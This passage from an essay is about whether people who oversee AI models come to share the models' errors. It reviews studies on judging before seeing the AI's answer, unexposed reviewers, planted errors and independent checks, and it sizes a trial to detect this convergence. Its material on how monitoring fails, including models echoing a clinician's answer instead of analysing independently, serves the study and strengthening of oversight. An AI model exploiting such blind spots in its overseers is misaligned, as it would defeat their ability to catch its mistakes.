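Safety research could also be narrow for reasons that have little to do with models. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a small field whose members often live near each other, share friends and funders, and publish on the same few websites. According to the article, this lets them work fast, but their research clusters in a few areas and gets too little outside scrutiny. One example is the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called it "misguided" and attributes it to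 the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of the field, is also Transformer's main funder.

A similar simulation from 2007 by Lazer and Friedman, which O'Brien and colleagues built on, supports this explanation. It included no AI, and communities whose members often copied each other did better at first but worse in the long run. A close-knit field might therefore produce ten similar proposals without anyone using a chatbot. But it would have less variety to spare if its members then began taking their ideas from the same models.

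If insularity is the main cause, the ideas of safety researchers who avoid language models should resemble one another as much as the ideas of those who use them. If models are adding to the problem, the users' ideas should be more alike and closer to what the models suggest. This comparison would understate the models' effect if, as Sourati expects, non-users come under pressure to conform to users.

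## How independent judgement can be protected and measured

Protecting independent judgement has drawbacks, so people who agree on the evidence can still disagree about whether it is worthwhile. An employer who took away an assistant like the one that helped the law students in Worledge and colleagues' study would probably let more defective cases through now, to guard against a loss that nobody has measured.

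People who think convergence weakens oversight would answer that the loss of independent judgement is hard to see once it happens and may be hard to reverse. But few measures require people to stop using the model. Some make people less likely to defer to it, some might slow convergence or reveal it, and others leave the overseer's judgement unchanged and add a check that doesn't miss the same errors.

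### Recording a judgement before seeing the model's

One of the easiest measures is to hide the model's verdict until the overseer has recorded her own. She then has to look at the case herself and has her own view to compare with the model's if the two disagree.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this as one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people before they can accept an AI's answer. The results come from 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

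When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion with an explanation chose the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people with a forcing design and 49% for people with no AI. The forcing designs therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. Over all the meals, people did about as well with forcing designs as with explanations alone (57% and 56%), though they found the forcing designs more complex. The three forcing designs did not differ detectably from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first is the best of them.

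Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce the bias that an AI's recommendations introduced into decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of 70 doctors who used a customised version of GPT-4 on diagnostic cases. Doctors who recorded their own assessment before using the model scored 82%, and doctors who could use it from the start scored 85%, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the doctors who started with the model scored about nine points higher, a statistically significant difference. The doctors who judged first also took about a minute longer on cases that lasted ten or eleven minutes, but that difference could be chance.

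This result is weak evidence against judging first, because the model alone scored close to 90%, so moving towards its answer was usually right. The trial also measured the overall quality of the doctors' answers, not how many of the model's errors each group caught, which matters more for oversight.

The model's second opinion was also less independent than it looked, because doctors pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case. Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it hadn't. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) later reported simulations on data from this trial. GPT-4o listed at least three of the doctor's possible diagnoses 8.3% of the time when it worked alone and 79.4% of the time after it had seen the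 doctor's answers.

Researchers gave 21 model configurations the reasoning of an imaginary clinician who had missed the right diagnosis. The models then included the right diagnosis in their answers 5.4 percentage points less often on average, and GPT-4o did so almost 30 points less often. So an overseer should record her judgement somewhere the model can't read it. Otherwise the model may repeat her mistake, and she may take that as confirmation.

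Judging before seeing the AI's answer could also make people stubborn. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), which proposes this practice for accountants, leaves open whether it reduces harmful reliance or entrenches a wrong first answer. Berger and colleagues found that people switched to an AI's answer only 34% of the time when it correctly disagreed with their first answer.

Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In their reanalysis of ten datasets, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice, but it required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

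On the cases that the AI got wrong, letting a second person settle disagreements between the first person and the AI was about 12 points less accurate than giving people advice. The second person often made the same mistake as the AI and so overruled a colleague who had been right. An organisation that mainly wants to catch a model's errors should therefore investigate disagreements instead of settling them by a vote.

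None of this helps an overseer whose judgement has already shifted towards the model's. If the reviewer no longer notices missing ownership checks, she will record that the invoice code is fine and then find that the model agrees. Her employer will have two verdicts that look independent, and may trust them more than if she had openly copied the model. But judging first leaves a record of her unaided verdicts, which her employer could check for drift.

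### Questions and warnings

Other safeguards make people question a model's work after they have seen it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Some had to identify each plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

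The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort, and combining the questions seemed to bring no further benefit. But people thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so an employer who chose safeguards by asking overseers which they preferred could easily pick a less effective one.

Warnings are even easier to provide, and Vicente and Matute tested whether they reduce the errors people keep making after an AI's help is removed. Their other experiments used general warnings, but in one with 175 students, they told some that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were right, and gave the rest no figure.

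In the second half of the phase with the AI, students who had read that 20% of the AI's answers were wrong repeated its error less often than students given no figure. Once the AI was off, the three groups did not differ significantly. They also didn't differ in how they classified ambiguous samples, so this experiment gives little reason to think that stating an error rate prevents convergence. A warning takes only a sentence, so it is worth including, but an employer shouldn't rely on it.

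### Unexposed reviewers, unaided practice and planted errors

An organisation could keep some of its reviewers away from models altogether. Their judgement can't drift towards a model they never use, so the organisation can compare other reviewers' results with theirs.

The benefit can be large even if the unexposed reviewers are less accurate. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and a reviewer who uses it catches 63 of them, as in the earlier example of someone with a 10% error rate and an error correlation (ρ) of 0.3. A second user of the model who misses the same errors adds nothing to that total. Suppose instead that the second reviewer is unexposed and wrong 20% of the time, and that her misses are unrelated to her colleague's. The pair then catches about 93 errors if her errors are also unrelated to the model's, or about 84 if she starts with a ρ of 0.2.

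No study of working overseers has tested keeping some reviewers from using models. The closest evidence is O'Brien and colleagues' simulation, in which a community did best when only half its members had the AI. Reviewers without a model would be slower, and probably less accurate on most cases. They may be hard to find, since many new recruits will already have used a model for years. They would also still read colleagues' reports and code that models had helped to write.

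Regular unaided practice is easier to arrange. Ghanem recommends scheduling it and periodically measuring how many planted faults each reviewer catches without the model. A reviewer who works unaided for half a day a week loses the model's help for a tenth of her time, but her employer can limit the loss by running the model on the same code afterwards.

Ghanem offers this as a remedy for skill loss and reports no experiment on it. It may do less to prevent convergence. In Vicente and Matute's 2023 study, people kept making the AI's error across 40 unaided samples with no significant decline, though they apparently received no feedback. A reviewer who practises without the model but never learns what she missed may just repeat the errors she picked up from it. The practice would need to include the kinds of flaws the model misses, and someone would need to show her the right answers.

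Planted errors can supply that feedback. Someone inserts known flaws into the work overseers check and counts how many they catch. This also keeps people alert, according to research by Parasuraman and Manzey that Ghanem cites. Experts in that research stopped watching a system closely when it was reliably right and became vigilant again when its reliability varied.

Planted errors are a good way to measure how much people defer to a model. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted plausible misinformation into a model's answers and measured how much of it influenced people's finished work. To measure whether reviewers have come to share the model's errors, an employer would have to plant flaws in work that they check without the model.

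Writing realistic flaws to plant takes time, and one of them may stay in the product. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted flaws. An employer that trains and tests people on the same flaws will measure only how well they remember them, so it needs separate sets for training and testing.

### Checks that don't learn from text

Some tools can catch errors without sharing a language model's biases. A proof checker tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from fixed rules. A static analyser searches a program's code, without running it, for patterns that the analyser's designers defined as faults. Both tools apply the same criteria however common a flaw is in the text that models learn from, and their results don't change if an overseer comes to share the model's errors.

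Ghanem prefers such tools to other models wherever they are available, but points out that they cover only what someone specified. His example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof that the code meets its specification. The proof depends on that specification being right, and on assumptions about the hardware and other software. He adds that static analysers do not cover "authorisation logic", the rules about who may do what.

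The missing ownership check is that kind of flaw. An analyser can't detect it unless someone writes down the rule that customers may read only their own invoices. If the reviewer asks the coding assistant to write the rules, it may leave this one out for the same reason it left out the check. These tools move part of the overseer's work from reading code to deciding what the code should do, where her blind spots still matter. But once a rule is written, it protects every later release, regardless of who reviews it.

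### Assistants from another developer

An organisation could also give its reviewers a second assistant from a different company, but it would have to pay for another subscription and the reviewers would have more comments to read. Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest the benefit would be small. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models acting as judges repeated the confident errors of a differently built model far more often than a baseline rate, though not on every dataset.

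More favourable evidence comes from an experiment with coding agents, cited by Ghanem, in which a majority vote among three versions of a program reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study he cites, a vote among five models brought less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the models had failed independently. A second model can therefore be useful to an organisation even when its judgement is far from independent of the first model's.

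*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which ratings based on other models helped physicians resist one model's errors. In the trial, 72 physicians received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, with deliberate errors in three. The group that also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating based on three models from different families scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

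The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The researchers also inserted the errors themselves, so the three rating models were not especially likely to make the same ones. If ChatGPT makes its own mistake, a similar model may well make it too, and the light could still be green.

A second assistant mainly reduces deference, because the reviewer has a reason to look again when the two disagree. It might also slow convergence if she alternates between them, because she would never see one consistent pattern of errors for long. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it wouldn't help with errors that both assistants make.

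### When another opinion is worth having

Collecting more judgements is expensive and does not help if the new judges share the old ones' bias. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing the next step when people and AI systems label data and may share a bias. After each judgement, the method can accept the label, have another judge inspect it, get a new label, send the case to a final arbiter or leave it unresolved. It chooses by planning several steps ahead and weighing the resources each check uses against the harm a wrong label would cause.

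Unlike other methods, JABER tracks both whether the label is right and whether a shared bias is affecting the judges. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a label is right and a separate 30% chance that the judges share a bias in its favour. Without the bias, each judge supports a right label 73% of the time and a wrong one 27%. With the bias, each judge supports the label 73% of the time whether it is right or wrong.

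If about 73% of a long series of judges support the label, two explanations remain. Either the label is right and the judges are unbiased, which had a starting probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, or the label is wrong and the judges are biased, which had one of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Further inspections can't distinguish these explanations, so the probability that the label is right settles at 0.49/0.58, or about 84%. A method that treated the judges as independent would become almost certain of the label, even if it was wrong.

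Yang and colleagues tested JABER on 40 factual claims, using language models as all the judges. They gave the models that inspected and relabelled the claims a shared background account, which was sometimes false. In one case, the account dated the publication of *The Hobbit* a day too late, and both models backed the wrong label. JABER estimated a 76% chance that this label was right, which was too low to accept the label, so it sent the claim to a different model that hadn't seen the account. That model corrected the label.

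JABER got all 40 labels right, while a version that assumed independent judges made one mistake. But several simpler methods also made no mistakes, and one that fixed the order of the checks in advance cost exactly as much as JABER. JABER's advantage also depended on the penalties for wrong and unresolved labels. With lower penalties, it cost 19% more than a version that tracked the two questions separately.

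Further opinions from language models can do little to distinguish right labels from wrong ones. In another of their analyses, which used a difficult set of comparisons between chatbot answers, further judgements from language models supported wrong labels 68.5% of the time and right ones 68.8%.

JABER doesn't prevent convergence, and it needs advance estimates of how strongly each judge shares the bias. An organisation might use a human expert as the final arbiter because it assumes that her errors are unrelated to the models'. If she has converged with them, JABER will rely on her judgement too heavily until someone measures the overlap between her errors and theirs.

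### Measuring how often people and models fail together

One way to measure that overlap is the coincident-failure ratio, which is the number of shared errors divided by the number expected if the errors were independent. In the first example of 1,000 claims, the reviewer and the model share 56 errors when ρ is 0.3. The expected number is 20, so the ratio is 56/20, or 2.8. A ratio of 1 means their errors are independent, and a ratio below 1 means she is especially good at catching this model's errors.

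The ratio also equals one miss rate divided by another. The reviewer misses 56% of the model's errors and 20% of errors in general, and 56 divided by 20 is again 2.8. For code, Ghanem proposes measuring the general miss rate on flaws planted independently of the model.

Without those planted flaws, the ratio would be 1 for any reviewer, however much her errors overlapped with the model's. Suppose an employer tests the reviewer only on 100 flaws that the model made and failed to notice, and she misses 56 of them. If the employer takes 56% as her general miss rate, it will expect her to miss 56 of those 100 flaws, which is exactly how many she missed, so the ratio is 1. Asking the model to invent the planted flaws would cause a milder version of the same problem, because it would probably produce the kinds of flaws it already checks for.

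Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each kind of flaw, since a reviewer may be independent of a model on memory errors but not on authorisation errors. He also recommends measuring it again whenever the model changes, keeping the test items secret, and replacing them regularly.

A high ratio doesn't prove convergence. In the earlier example with 800 routine claims and 200 hard ones, the reviewer shared 40 errors with the model before she had learned anything from it, a ratio of 2. After a year they shared 50, a ratio of 2.5. Only the increase could be evidence of convergence, and only if the test items and the model stayed the same.

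Like ρ, the ratio can rise while a reviewer becomes a better safeguard. For the reviewer whose error rate fell to 8%, joint errors fell from 56 to 49, but the number expected under independence fell to eight, so the ratio rose from 2.8 to about 6.1. Anyone who reports the ratio should therefore also report the number of joint errors.

### A trial that could detect convergence

Researchers could test whether working with a model causes reviewers to share its errors by randomly assigning them to several months of heavy model use or none. Everyone would take an unaided test before and after, on human-written code that the model had not commented on. Half the flaws in the test would be ones that one specific version of the model reliably misses, and half would be ones it reliably catches. The researchers would match the two sets for difficulty, using the results of people who had never used the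 model. They would also include sound code, so that nobody could score well by objecting to everything.

The table shows what different effects of heavy use would look like if reviewers who used no model caught 80% of the flaws in both sets.

| Effect of heavy use | Catch rate on flaws the model misses | Catch rate on flaws the model catches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Convergence | 70% | 80% |
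| Skill loss | 70% | 70% |
| General learning | 90% | 90% |
| Convergence and general learning together | 80% | 90% |

The last row shows why researchers need both sets. If they tested people only on flaws that the model misses, they would see no change and might conclude that heavy use had no effect.

The number of judgements needed to detect a fall from 80% to 70% follows from the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

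judgements per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The formula assumes that every judgement is independent, but one reviewer's judgements resemble each other because some reviewers are better at the job than others. If each reviewer judges 20 flaws from a set and the correlation within a person is 0.05, the number of judgements must rise by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. Each group then needs about 570 judgements, or 29 reviewers.

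This is enough only to detect the fall on flaws the model misses. To show that the fall is larger on those flaws than on the other set, researchers need at least another 20 judgements from each reviewer. About the same number of reviewers may be enough if people who do well on one set also tend to do well on the other. If performance on the two sets is unrelated, the trial needs about 53 reviewers per group.

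A correlation of 0.05 may also be too low. People who had used the AI in Vicente and Matute's 2023 study varied widely, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.6. If heavy users of a language model varied that much, a study would need about 115 reviewers per group to detect even the fall on the first set.

The group without a model would probably be the hardest part to arrange, since an employer would have to give up months of AI help for dozens of reviewers. These reviewers would also need to avoid models at home, and might still pick up habits from colleagues who used one. Testing everyone again after the heavy users had spent a month without the model would show whether any change lasted.

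Researchers should also record how many flaws each group catches in its ordinary work. Heavy users might do worse alone and still catch more with the model than the other group catches without it. An employer could then reasonably accept some convergence. If a trial with 29 reviewers per group found no significant fall, a fall too small for it to detect could still have occurred. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take about 107 reviewers per group, even with the lower correlation.
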